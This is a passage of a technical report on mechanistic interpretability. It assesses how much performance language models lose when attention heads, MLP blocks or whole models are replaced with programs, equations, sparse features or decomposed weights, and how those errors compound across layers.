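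On six multiple-choice tests of science, common sense and reasoning, scores held up until programs had replaced 30–40% of the heads. But deleting the same heads gave almost the same scores up to about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's, so Hayes and colleagues go too far in concluding that their method "can almost completely capture" what those heads do. Each test also used only 200 questions, so each score has a margin of error of up to seven percentage points.

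Many heads remain poorly described, with overlaps below 60%. The programs could also call spaCy, a language-processing library whose standard English grammar tools are small neural networks, so a full transcription would have to replace those too.

### Equations for MLP blocks

Tan and colleagues used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits measurements. Their software keeps several populations of random formulas and repeatedly picks the best formulas from small groups. It changes or recombines parts of these and records the most accurate formula found at each length.

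This works well when a component has few inputs and a single job. In networks that model moving particles, one component can only learn the force between two particles, and the search recovered the correct laws for springs and electric charges. An MLP block in a language model is much harder. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 28 layers, each block takes in 1,536 numbers, expands them to 8,960 and reduces them to 1,536 again. No formula search can cope with that many variables, so the researchers compressed the data first:

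1. Record the vectors going into and out of a block on about 178,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.
2. Find the 32 directions along which the inputs vary most, and the 8 along which the outputs vary most. This is principal component analysis.
3. Search for eight equations, one for each output direction, in terms of the 32 input values. The equations can use addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines and exponentials.
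4. Run the model with the equations in place of the block, and turn their eight results back into a vector of 1,536 numbers.

They did this for every layer separately and ranked the layers by how much each replacement raised perplexity. Then they replaced the layers cumulatively, starting with the least harmful replacement. As one control, they skipped the same blocks entirely. As another, they compressed the inputs and outputs but ran the original block in between. The original model's perplexity was 10.79, and the table shows how much each change added.

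| Blocks changed | Equations | Compression with the original block | Blocks skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 3.42 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 |

For up to three blocks, the equations did almost exactly as much damage as compression alone, so nearly all the damage came from compressing the data into a few directions. Compression does harm because the block can then change the running sum along only eight directions. The analysis picks the directions with the most variation, but a direction that varies little can still determine which word comes next.

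With five or more blocks, the equations did better than the original blocks running on compressed data. Perhaps the original blocks perform badly on compressed inputs because they were not trained on anything like them, while short equations produce milder errors. But the equations also add errors of their own. In the model's second layer, compression alone added 4.8 to perplexity, while the equations added 1,982. The researchers replaced only the ten least harmful layers, so they never had to include that one.

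The equations are less readable than they look. In a formula such as $x_6 x_{13} + 0.4x_2$ (an invented example), each variable is a weighted mixture of all 1,536 numbers and has no stated meaning. By this report's standard, such a formula is no better than the printed neuron. Tan and colleagues mainly wanted to make the model faster here, and replacing the first block sped it up by about 2.4%.

### Sentences for sparse features

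Instead of compressing a block into a few unnamed directions, researchers can expand it into thousands of sparse features and try to say what each one means. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, did this for one MLP block of Pythia 160M, a small open language model with 12 layers. They used a transcoder, a wider substitute that learns to imitate the block. Theirs had 32,768 features, of which only 32 were active on any token. They then replaced the part of the transcoder that decides which features are active:

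1. Show a language model some passages in which a feature is active, and ask it for one sentence describing what they have in common.
2. Give the sentence and a new passage to another copy of a language model, and ask how strongly the last token fits the description, on a scale from 0 to 9.
3. Adjust the predictions so that each feature is active about as often, and as strongly, as the real one. If a feature is active on one token in 1,000, only the highest 0.1% of its predictions stay above zero.
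4. Keep the 32 largest predictions for the token, and let the transcoder turn them into an output vector as before.

Replacing one of the model's 12 blocks with the transcoder alone raised the loss to that of a version trained on only 25% of the data. The forecast requires twice that percentage for a whole model. With sentences for all the features, the figure fell to between 10% and 15%, about the same as setting the block's output to zero. Without step 3, the model performed as if it had barely been trained.

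False positives were the main cause. On a typical token, 32 features are active and 32,736 are not. A predictor that correctly recognised 99% of the inactive features would still wrongly mark about 327 as active, or ten for every feature that really is active. Paulo and Belrose measured the actual recognition rate for inactive features at around 80%.

| Inactive features recognised correctly | False positives per token |
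|---|---|
| 80% (roughly the measured rate) | 6,547 |
| 99% | 327 |
| 99.9% | 33 |
| 99.99% | 3 |

A description therefore has to be right about a feature's absence nearly every time. The adjustment in step 3 removes most of the false positives but also many correct predictions, so the result was no better than deleting the block.

The sentences are unlikely to be that precise, because the language model that wrote them mostly looked for what active passages had in common. It might write "words about food" for a feature that responds only to food in recipes. Paulo and Belrose suggest showing it pairs of similar features so that it has to describe the difference. They also found that the rewritten model beat deletion when they calibrated step 3 on the same passages they were testing. They expected a larger calibration sample to have a similar effect, but it would have taken too much compute,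 since 10,000 passages already required 327 million predictions. The model that made the predictions, Llama 3 8B, is weak by current standards, so repeating the experiment today would probably give better results.

### The share replaced, counted in weights

The three experiments on components look more alike when we count the weights they replaced. The programs for a quarter of the heads in GPT-2 small, TinyLlama and Llama-3B replace only 2–3% of the models' weights.

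| Experiment | Part replaced | Share of the model's weights | Cost | Compared with deleting the part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues | Attention proportions in a quarter of heads | 2–3% | 16% higher perplexity at best | Better in two models, about equal in TinyLlama |
| Tan and colleagues | One MLP block | 2.7% | 4% higher perplexity | Avoids about a fifth of the damage |
| Tan and colleagues | Four MLP blocks | 10.7% | 24% higher perplexity | Avoids about a third of the damage |
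| Paulo and Belrose | Most of one MLP block | Up to 2.9% | Loss of a version trained on 10–15% of the data | About equal |

The figures for programs and equations are for the parts that were easiest to replace, so the figures for an average part would probably be worse. Some replacements also need many numbers of their own. Each of Tan and colleagues' blocks still needs about 61,000 numbers to convert between the model's vectors and the equations' variables, though this is far fewer than the 41 million weights it replaces. Paulo and Belrose replaced a block of about 4.7 million weights, but the part of the transcoder that they kept has more than 25 million, and the sentences also need an 8-billion-weight language model to read them.

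## How much is lost when a whole model is rewritten in sparse features?

Much of the damage in Paulo and Belrose's experiment came from the transcoder, before they replaced any of it with sentences. In most plans for transcribing a large model, researchers likewise first rewrite the model in sparse features, then label the features and turn the labels into rules. The first step doesn't produce a transcription, since sparse features are still numerical, but it limits what the later steps can achieve, because rules that imitated the features perfectly would also reproduce their errors.

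### Autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a vector from inside the model using a few directions from a large dictionary. This helps show what the model represents at that point, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder instead predicts an MLP block's output from its input, so it can replace the block. Training usually balances the error against a penalty for having many features active.

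Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a cross-layer transcoder at Anthropic, in which each feature can write to its own layer and to every later one. It predicts the output of the MLP block at layer $\ell$ as

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k\to\ell} a^{k}$$

Here $a^k$ lists the activations of the features at layer $k$, nearly all of which are zero. Each column of the matrix $W^{k\to\ell}$ is the vector that one feature adds at layer $\ell$ when its activation is 1. Because a feature can add to later layers directly, one early feature can replace a long chain of features. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer version used only features in the first layer.

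### Half of the top tokens

The 2024 autoencoder that recovered 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute replaced the running vector at a single layer. A year later, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all 17 MLP blocks of a small language model at once. Their largest cross-layer transcoder had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on a typical token. The replacement model kept the original attention heads, and its most likely next token matched the original model's on about 50% of test prompts.

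The test was harder than predicting ordinary text because it excluded easy tokens, using only prompts that the original model completed correctly while giving its answer a probability below 80%. Agreement on all text would probably be well above 50%, but the forecast requires 95% with the attention heads replaced too. Errors also build up from layer to layer, because the transcoder was trained on the original model's vectors but has to work with vectors altered by its own errors in earlier layers.

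The 50% figure applies only to the small model. Ameisen and colleagues also trained cross-layer transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, but its reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the small model.

### Error terms

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues made the replacement exact:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record the proportions its attention heads compute and the factors its normalisation steps divide by, and hold both fixed.
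2. At every token and layer, subtract the transcoder's prediction from the MLP block's real output. If the block adds 5.0 in some direction and the transcoder predicts 4.2, the difference is 0.8.
3. Add these differences, the error terms, back in as constants.

The outputs then match the original's on that prompt. On any other prompt the 0.8 would be wrong, and finding the right value would require running the original model again. With error terms, even a transcoder that always predicted zero would match the original perfectly. Error terms help trace what a model did on one input, but a match that relies on them is not evidence that the features could replace the model.

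Error terms mark the parts of a computation that the features miss. In one example from the small model, the researchers could trace about 61% of the influence on the output through features to the words of the prompt, and the rest started at error terms. The share from error terms can be much larger on strange inputs. Haiku refused a request for malware that was typed in scrambled spelling and random capitals. Almost everything the researchers could trace over the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't work out what had triggered the refusal. An auditor would especially want to understand prompts like this one.

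Holding the attention proportions fixed hides other steps. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the features showed it taking the letter "B" from the correct option but not how it had recognised 1945 as the answer.

An exact match on one prompt also doesn't mean the two models work in the same way. When the researchers altered features in both, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in the layers after that. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives a possible reason. In a toy network whose real workings were known, cross-layer transcoders replaced multi-step calculations with sums of one-step shortcuts that gave the same answers. Common sparsity penalties can encourage this. The Copenhagen example may be a mild case, since Ameisen and colleagues point out that the shorter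 version leaves out how features for Copenhagen and Denmark seemed to reinforce each other across layers. Such shortcuts could mislead an auditor because they may work on ordinary text but fail on inputs that the network's own method handles correctly.

### When features look like rules

Arithmetic shows how the second stage might go. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded which features were active on each. Some features worked like entries in an addition table. One was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and it strengthened answers ending in 5. Other features tracked the approximate size of the answer, and the model combined the two. A programmer could write most of this as rules.

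The researchers needed a complete list of inputs to label the features correctly. They had earlier labelled the same features from examples in ordinary text and made many mistakes. For example, they thought the 6-and-9 feature detected any sum ending in 5, which would wrongly include 7 + 8. No one can list every input for a feature about politeness or legal language, so many wrong labels would go unnoticed.

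Features can also be narrower than the rule a person would want. The researchers found twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during", but no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and larger dictionaries split the cases more finely. A transcriber who adds features to reduce the loss may therefore end up with many more rules to write.

### Dividing up the weights

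Transcoders imitate a block with a different kind of function, so their features need not correspond to anything in the network. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire tried dividing up the network's own weights instead. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, to a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces plus a remainder:

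$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each piece measures how far the incoming vector points along $v_c$ and adds that much of $u_c$ to the result. A 768-by-768 attention matrix contains 589,824 numbers, while one piece contains 1,536. The remainder $\Delta$ is whatever the pieces leave out, and training keeps it small.

Any matrix can be split in endless ways, so the researchers wanted pieces of which only a few matter for any one token. Training repeats four steps:

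1. A second neural network estimates, from 0 to 1, how necessary each piece is for each token.
2. The program weakens the pieces that seem unnecessary. It can set a piece with an estimate of 0 to any strength from zero to full, and a piece with an estimate of 0.7 to anything from 0.7 to full.
3. It chooses some of these strengths at random and others by searching for the combination that does the most damage.
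4. It adjusts the pieces and the estimates so that the model's predictions change as little as possible. Penalties discourage relying on many pieces at once or on the same piece too often.

The damaging combinations matter because pieces can cancel each other out. Suppose one piece adds 3 to some quantity and another subtracts 3. Deleting both changes nothing, so a test that always removed them together would class both as unnecessary. Deleting either one alone would change the quantity by 3, showing that both have an effect.

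The researchers allowed 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were used at all. The model used an average of 205 of them per token. Those 10,000 pieces contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on which matrices they belong to, while the original matrices contain about 28 million. So the decomposition makes the model easier to take apart, but not clearly shorter. It also leaves out the table of token vectors, which holds more than half of this small model's weights. That table would hold a much smaller share of a frontier model's weights.

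The researchers then ran the model on the pieces alone, without the remainders.

| Pieces used | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unnecessary pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with an estimate above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with an estimate above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
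| Each piece scaled by its estimate | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with an estimate above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Using all the pieces at full strength mainly confirms that they nearly add up to the original weights. It doesn't help a reader, because every token still uses all 10,000 pieces. Random strengths have a similar problem, because most of the supposedly unnecessary pieces are still partly on. For a transcription, the most important rows are those where the unnecessary pieces are deleted, so that a reader can ignore them. In those rows, the model recovers 8–12% of its compute, and its perplexity is about 26–36% higher than the original's.

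That is about the same percentage as for the GPT-4 autoencoder, but with every layer decomposed, including attention. The comparison is rough because the share of compute recovered depends on how fast the original model's loss was still falling at the end of training. Here, a rise of only 0.01 in the loss is equivalent to losing 18% of the compute. Still, the forecast requires 50%, and the percentage here does not yet include any losses from labelling the pieces. Someone would also have to replace the second network, which determines when each piece is necessary, with readable rules.

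The decomposition did much worse when the researchers searched harder for damaging combinations, even though the search could change only what the method had classed as unnecessary. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. A divergence of 25 means that, on a geometric average, the altered model gives the tokens the original expected tens of billions of times less probability than the original did.

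Presumably, thousands of these pieces each affect the output slightly, and a long search finds a way to make the effects add up. Gross and colleagues had a similar problem with structureless errors, which weakened their proofs. The Goodfire researchers argue that complete resistance to such attacks isn't necessarily desirable, and no ordinary text would set the pieces to these strengths. But anyone who wanted to prove that a model never does something would have to limit the combined effect of everything left out, and the long searches suggest that this limit would be very loose.

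The method still has advantages over transcoders. When the researchers replaced all four MLP blocks, their pieces raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder with the same number of active parts. That lead disappeared when they trained all the methods towards the same objectives, though each transcoder then did well mainly on the objective it was trained for. Decomposition also works on attention, where most pieces spanned several heads, which may partly explain why so many individual heads were hard to imitate with a Python program. The researchers also carried out a small version of this forecast's editing test: they rewrote by hand the part of the model that predicts words for emotions, and the edits had the effects they expected.

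### Many transcoder features are neurons

The MLP block's own neurons are another set of terms that already exist in the network. Researchers had mostly given up on them because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski returned to them in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate features and keeping only the few dozen strongest on each token.

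Pruning the neurons worked badly on its own. But when the researchers trained one matrix to correct the output, the pruned neurons gave predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders did, across several open models. Transcoders were still much better at reproducing the MLP block's output, so some of the detail in that output must have little effect on the next token. The comparison slightly favours the neurons, because the researchers trained the correcting matrix partly on the model's final predictions, while transcoders are usually trained only to match the block they replace.

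Many of the transcoders' features were also near-copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions nearly match those of a single neuron. Neuron features were rare in the early layers of Google's Gemma models. In the late layers, they made up 6–37% of the features, depending on model size, but 58–83% of the activity. They also accounted for nearly all of the transcoders' success in predicting how small changes to a block's input would change its output.

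The other features were less reliable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random numbers they started from. They then counted how many features from the first run had a close match in the second.

| Features in each transcoder | Matched in the second run | Matched and neuron features | Share of activity from matched features |
|---|---|---|---|
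| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 21.6% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

Making the dictionary about 30 times as large only doubled the number of matched features. In the largest dictionary, about 98% of the features had no close match. In this kind of transcoder, many features that did not copy neurons also stayed fairly close to their random starting points. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists instability between training runs among their known failure modes.

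Two teams could therefore transcribe the same network with the same method and end up with mostly different vocabularies. Andrews and colleagues asked in 1995 that rules stay consistent when a network is retrained, but here the vocabularies could differ even though the network hasn't changed. Both programs might still predict the network's behaviour well. But a rule about an unstable feature is weak evidence of how the network works, and labels written for one transcoder would be hard to reuse on another.

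Neurons avoid the problem of random starting points, because every team would find the same ones in a given network. However, they are harder to read. Gemma's neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when most strongly active, but their weaker activations mixed more unrelated subjects. In a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature actually responded to the phrase about 76% of the time, and the best neuron almost never did. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons were active, each with several meanings, while the transcoder had features specifically for red, made by combining two to four neurons.

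A transcriber may therefore have to choose between stable terms and readable ones. The evidence against transcoder features is not yet decisive, because the counts above come from a single layer and a strict definition of a match, and another type of transcoder had many features that recurred without copying neurons. But the results weaken the hope that bigger dictionaries will eventually converge on one true list of the model's concepts.

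### High scores on narrow tests

Some replacements have scored far higher than 50%. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used transcoders to replace the MLP blocks of four Qwen-3 models, the largest with 14 billion weights. The replacements had the same top token as the originals on 97–99% of prompts, disagreeing on only two to four of the 150 prompts for each model.

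All these prompts came from a system for storing and recalling facts about a user. Each ended partway through a fixed format, and the researchers compared one token per prompt. In a third of the prompts, that token was just the start of one of four commands: add, update, delete or none. The original model was probably far more certain here than on Anthropic's prompts, which excluded cases where the model was confident. Mao and colleagues don't say whether they included error terms in this check. If they did, the agreement would be high even if the transcoders were poor.

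Test results for image classifiers depend heavily on which part of the computation is replaced. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, replaced MLP blocks in CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. CLIP divides an image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and adds one summary token that it uses for the final classification. When they replaced all 12 MLP blocks for the summary token alone, accuracy on a 100-class test stayed at 61.7%. When they replaced them for the patches too, accuracy fell to 51.1%. Replacing the summary token's own MLP computation does little harm because the token can draw on patches that the original blocks have already processed. A language model has no such division, because each token's vector can affect the predictions for all the tokens after it.

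The CLIP test also measures accuracy rather than fidelity, and a classifier can make fairly large internal errors without changing its choice among 100 classes. An experiment with an image generator succeeded while replacing even less of the model at once. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders for 32 MLP blocks of FLUX.1[schnell], which draws pictures from text. Suppressing four features raised the share of pictures with the colour the prompt asked for, such as white for a stop sign, from 36% to 82%. But transcoders replaced only the blocks containing those features. When the researchers traced what activated features in the image, about 30% of the total came from error terms. A picture can also look right after slight changes to thousands of its pixels, whereas one wrong token can break a program or reverse the meaning of a sentence.

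Another way to get a high score is to rewrite only what further training changed. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) compared language models before and after training to reason at length. They put the earlier model's MLP blocks into the later model and trained small transcoders to supply the difference. With 7 billion weights, the combined model's most likely next token differed from the later model's 9–14% of the time, compared with 28.5% without the transcoders. As few as 0.1 features were active per token on average. A version with 32 billion weights nearly matched the later model's scores on reasoning tests, writing answers thousands of tokens long.

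This is much easier than a full transcription because the original MLP blocks still do most of the computation, but the 7-billion-weight version falls short of 95% agreement. Training on another model's text caused some of that gap, since retraining the blocks themselves on the same text still left 8.5% of tokens different. The approach would be most useful to someone who already had a transcription of the earlier model. They could keep most of it and write new rules only for the difference, much as DEC kept half of XCON's rules from one year to the next.

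## How does the loss grow as more components are replaced?

Nobody has replaced every component of a language model with readable rules, so a forecast has to extrapolate from experiments that replaced a few. If replacing one block raises perplexity by 4%, replacing every block could damage the model modestly or cause it to collapse completely, depending on how the errors combine.

### Three ways errors could combine

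In the simplest case, losses add. *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem* (2024) proves a version of this for quantization, which compresses a model by rounding its weights to fewer bits. For small errors, the rise in loss is roughly

$$\Delta L \approx \sum_l c_l\, e_l^2$$

where $e_l$ is the error in layer $l$'s weights relative to their size, and $c_l$ is a constant for that layer. The errors are squared because training has already brought the loss close to a minimum, where a small step in any direction changes it very little. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) spells out the assumptions: the errors must be small, and the formula ignores any way that an error in one layer changes the damage done by an error in another. A program or an equation usually differs from the original block far more than a rounded copy does, so neither assumption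 is safe for transcription.

The layers' fidelities could instead multiply. If each of $n$ layers preserves a share $f$ of the model's behaviour, the whole model preserves $f^n$. To keep 90% over 100 layers, each layer can lose only about 0.1%, since $0.9^{1/100} \approx 0.999$. If each layer kept 99%, the model would keep only 37%. The forecast's requirement of 95% agreement allows a loss of about 0.05% per layer. This calculation assumes that the layers' errors fall on unrelated tokens and that no layer corrects another's error. If the errors mostly fall on the same difficult tokens, overall fidelity will be higher.

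Errors could also grow or shrink on their way through the network. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, describe this with the recurrence

$$R_{l+1} \approx G_l R_l + Q_l$$

Here $R_l$ is the error arriving at layer $l$, measured as its squared size relative to the correct vector's. $Q_l$ is the new error that the layer adds, and $G_l$ is the factor by which the layer multiplies the error it receives. Small differences in $G$ matter enormously in a deep model. If every layer adds the same error $Q$, the total after 100 layers is:

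| $G$ at every layer | Total error |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 $Q$ |
| 1 | 100 $Q$ |
| 1.05 | 2,610 $Q$ |

### What rounding the weights shows

Quantization is the best-studied case of introducing small errors into every layer at once. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) gives an upper bound in which each later block multiplies an early error by $1 + K$, where $K$ measures how strongly the block reacts to a change in its input. If $K$ is 0.1, an error in the first of 100 blocks could grow up to 12,500-fold.

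Real models do much better than this. *Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization* (2024) reports that when a single layer of OPT-2.7b, an older open model, was rounded, the error stayed at about the same level through all the later layers, so $G$ was close to 1. Zhou and colleagues rounded whole Qwen3 models to 3 bits per weight. In the smaller models, the middle layers kept amplifying the error, while in the larger ones they mostly passed it on unchanged or reduced it slightly. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, kept 31% of its above-chance test performance, and the largest, with 14 billion, kept 88%. This is encouraging for transcribing a frontier model. But at 2 bits all five sizes kept less than 9%, so size helps only while the errors stay fairly small.

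In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) found why trained models tolerate errors so well. They rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B and of an untrained copy with random weights to 4 bits. The rounding was equally accurate in both, but the final error was 5.5 times as large in the untrained copy. In the trained model, the error that each block added tended to partly cancel the error from earlier blocks. Over the first 48 of the 64 layers, this cancelled about half of the squared error that the blocks added. When they removed the cancelling part of the error in the middle layers, the final relative error roughly tripled.

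A transcription may not have this protection. Almost all of the cancellation came from how a block responds to an altered input, and rounding barely changes that response. An equation fitted only to the original model's vectors could respond quite differently to altered ones. The attention programs of Hayes and colleagues read the text itself and ignore the running vector, so earlier errors can't change the proportions they compute, but the programs can't correct those errors either.

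The loss also depends on the type of error. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) compared rounding a model's activations to 3 bits with adding random noise of the same size. The model kept 68% of its accuracy at continuing a pattern from earlier in the text with the noise, but only 0.1% with the rounding. The rounding errors did more harm because their signs followed a joint pattern across the vector. A rule that misses an exception also makes the same mistake every time, so tests with random noise probably underestimate the damage from rules.

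Rounding is also a useful benchmark for the forecast's thresholds. Chen, Beyer and colleagues report that 4-bit rounding lowered Qwen3-32B's scores on six standard tests by only 0.43 percentage points on average and raised its loss on web text by 0.019, but changed its most likely next token at 10.7% of positions. A routine compressed copy of a model would therefore fail the forecast's requirement of 95% agreement, so that requirement is stricter than it first appears. Symbolic replacement is still much less accurate than rounding. Rounding all 64 layers of Qwen3-32B raised its loss on Wikipedia text by 0.034, while replacing just the easiest MLP block of the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B with equations raised its loss on similar text by 0.040.

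### Why the first replacements look cheap

Researchers usually replace the easiest components first. This makes sense if they want to know how much they can replace for a given increase in loss, but it means the early part of the curve doesn't reliably predict the rest.

The best result of Hayes and colleagues, a 16% rise in perplexity, was for the quarter of attention heads that their programs matched best. Losses that add give perplexities that multiply, so if each remaining quarter costs at least as much, replacing all the heads multiplies perplexity by at least

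$$1.16^4 \approx 1.81$$

which is a rise of 0.59 in the loss. The true figure is probably higher, since the remaining heads match their programs less well and the first ones were often nearly removable. On the other hand, damage can level off once a model is already performing badly. The calculation also covers only the attention proportions.

For equations, we can separate the effect of ordering from the effect of combining errors, because Tan and colleagues measured what each MLP block costs alone as well as what groups of them cost together. One block added 0.444 to perplexity and four added 2.547, about 43% more than four times as much. The table converts their results into loss. Its second column assumes that every block costs as much as the easiest one, and its third adds up what the blocks cost separately. (The separate costs come from a different sample of Wikipedia text, which makes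 little difference.)

| Blocks replaced | Easiest block's cost × number of blocks | Sum of separate costs | Measured rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.163 | 0.164 | 0.212 |
| 7 | 0.285 | 0.296 | 0.464 |
| 10 | 0.407 | 0.448 | 1.040 |

The order of replacement hardly matters for the first ten blocks. Replacing the tenth-easiest block on its own raises the loss by only a third more than replacing the easiest, and this difference accounts for 0.04 of the total rise. Interaction between the errors accounts for 0.59, more than half.

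The order of replacement becomes the larger problem in the other 18 blocks, which Tan and colleagues replaced only one at a time. Multiplying the easiest block's loss increase by 28 predicts an increase of 1.1 for the whole model. Adding up the 28 blocks' separate increases gives 9.9, which would leave the model worse than random guessing even if the errors didn't interact. The first two blocks account for more than three-quarters of that total. Better equations might reduce the second block's increase to the amount caused by compressing its data, but the total would still be about 5.0, more than four times the estimate from the easiest block.

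### Interaction between replacements

The loss also grows faster as more sparse autoencoders are inserted. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) inserted them at several layers of Llama-3.1-8B at once. The loss was above 2.45 with one autoencoder, and it rose to 3.55 with three and 7.83 with seven. The second and third added an average of at most 0.55 each, while the next four added an average of 1.07. Each set used different layers, so the choice of layers may explain some of the difference.

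*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) suggests why replacing several components together can cause more loss than the sum of the losses from replacing each one alone. When researchers scaled an autoencoder's error up from zero, the model's predictions barely changed at first, then moved away from the original predictions at a roughly steady rate. The error from one replacement may be small enough to barely change the predictions, while the combined error from several is not.

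Some training methods can reduce the interaction. Tan and colleagues fitted each block's equations separately, using vectors from the unaltered model. Engineers who quantize models often work through the layers in order instead. They fit each layer using the vectors that the already rounded layers produce, so that it can compensate for some of the earlier error. Hu and colleagues trained the substitutes for all layers together. They also ran vectors from the altered model through the original's remaining layers, and vice versa, and penalised any resulting change in the predictions. When they used the substitutes in only some of the layers, the predictions were always closer to the original's than when they used all of them. This suggests that no layer depended on later ones to compensate for its errors. But their substitutes only had to supply the difference that further training had made.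 Joint fitting would also be harder with Python programs or sentences, because they can't be adjusted in small steps as weights can.

### Why a fixed rise in loss costs more as models improve

Suppose a method always raises the loss by the same amount, $\Delta$. The forecast scores it by pretraining compute recovered, and that score gets worse as the original model gets better. A common formula for how loss falls with training compute $C$ is

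$$L(C) = L_\infty + aC^{-\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. Let $C'$ be the compute at which the original model had the replacement's loss, $L + \Delta$. Subtracting $L_\infty$ from both losses and dividing gives

$$\left(\frac{C'}{C}\right)^{-\alpha} = \frac{L + \Delta - L_\infty}{L - L_\infty}$$

so the share of compute recovered is

$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{L - L_\infty}\right)^{-1/\alpha}$$

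Only the ratio of $\Delta$ to the avoidable loss, $L - L_\infty$, matters. As training improves the model, the avoidable loss shrinks, so the same $\Delta$ becomes a larger fraction of it. The table uses an $\alpha$ of 0.15, roughly what DeepMind's 2022 estimates imply for compute.

| Avoidable loss | Compute recovered if the loss rises by 0.1 | Largest rise that still recovers half |
|---|---|---|
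| 1.0 | 53% | 0.110 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 0.055 |
| 0.25 | 11% | 0.027 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.011 |

With this exponent, ten times as much compute reduces the avoidable loss by 29%. A transcription method would have to reduce the damage it causes by the same percentage to keep its score. Some of that reduction may come without improving the method, since larger models seem to amplify errors less.

The decomposed model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* provides a test of the formula. Fitting the formula to two of the published results, loss increases of 0.13 and 0.31, gives an avoidable loss of about 0.25 and an $\alpha$ of 0.32. It then predicts that increases of 0.23, 0.24 and 0.28 recover 13%, 12% and 9.5% of the compute, compared with measured values of 11.8%, 11.3% and 9.4%. The exponent is higher than 0.15 because these figures come from one small model's training run, not from a series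 of ever larger models. By the same fit, the loss could rise by only 0.06 for this model to recover half its compute. With the unnecessary pieces deleted, the decomposition raised the loss by 0.23 to 0.31, so that increase would have to fall to about a quarter of its size or less.

In a model with an avoidable loss of 0.5, the 4-bit rounding, which raises the loss by 0.019, would recover 78% of the compute. Attention programs, with an extrapolated rise of 0.59, would recover about 0.5%. The 0.5% is only an illustration, because Hayes and colleagues measured their rise on children's stories with small models, but it is a hundred times too low to pass.

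### Repairing the damage with more training

After replacing some components, researchers can train the rest of the model to compensate. Chen, Engels and Tegmark did this with low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to the weight matrices. They trained the adapters to make the altered model's probabilities match the original's. With one autoencoder in a Gemma 2 model, training on 15 million tokens removed 30–55% of the loss the autoencoder had added. The gains were larger with several autoencoders. In Llama-3.1-8B, the loss fell from 3.55 to 2.45 with three autoencoders and from 7.83 to 2.78 with seven. Training therefore seems able to repair much of the interaction between errors.

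However, the gains from different repairs don't necessarily add up. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) compared two small adapters with briefly retraining the autoencoder itself. Either adapter alone gave about 60% of the improvement from retraining, but adding one after retraining helped very little.

Removing whole layers is a harsher test, and some abilities are much harder to restore afterwards than others. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha et al., 2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models and trained the remaining layers on answers written by the original model. The best version of Llama-3.1-8B regained about 90% of its performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks where it had to write out an answer. The paper then trained pruned models on school mathematics problems, adjusting all the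 weights. Llama's score on new problems rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Mistral-7B reached 11.3%, compared with 46.1% before pruning.

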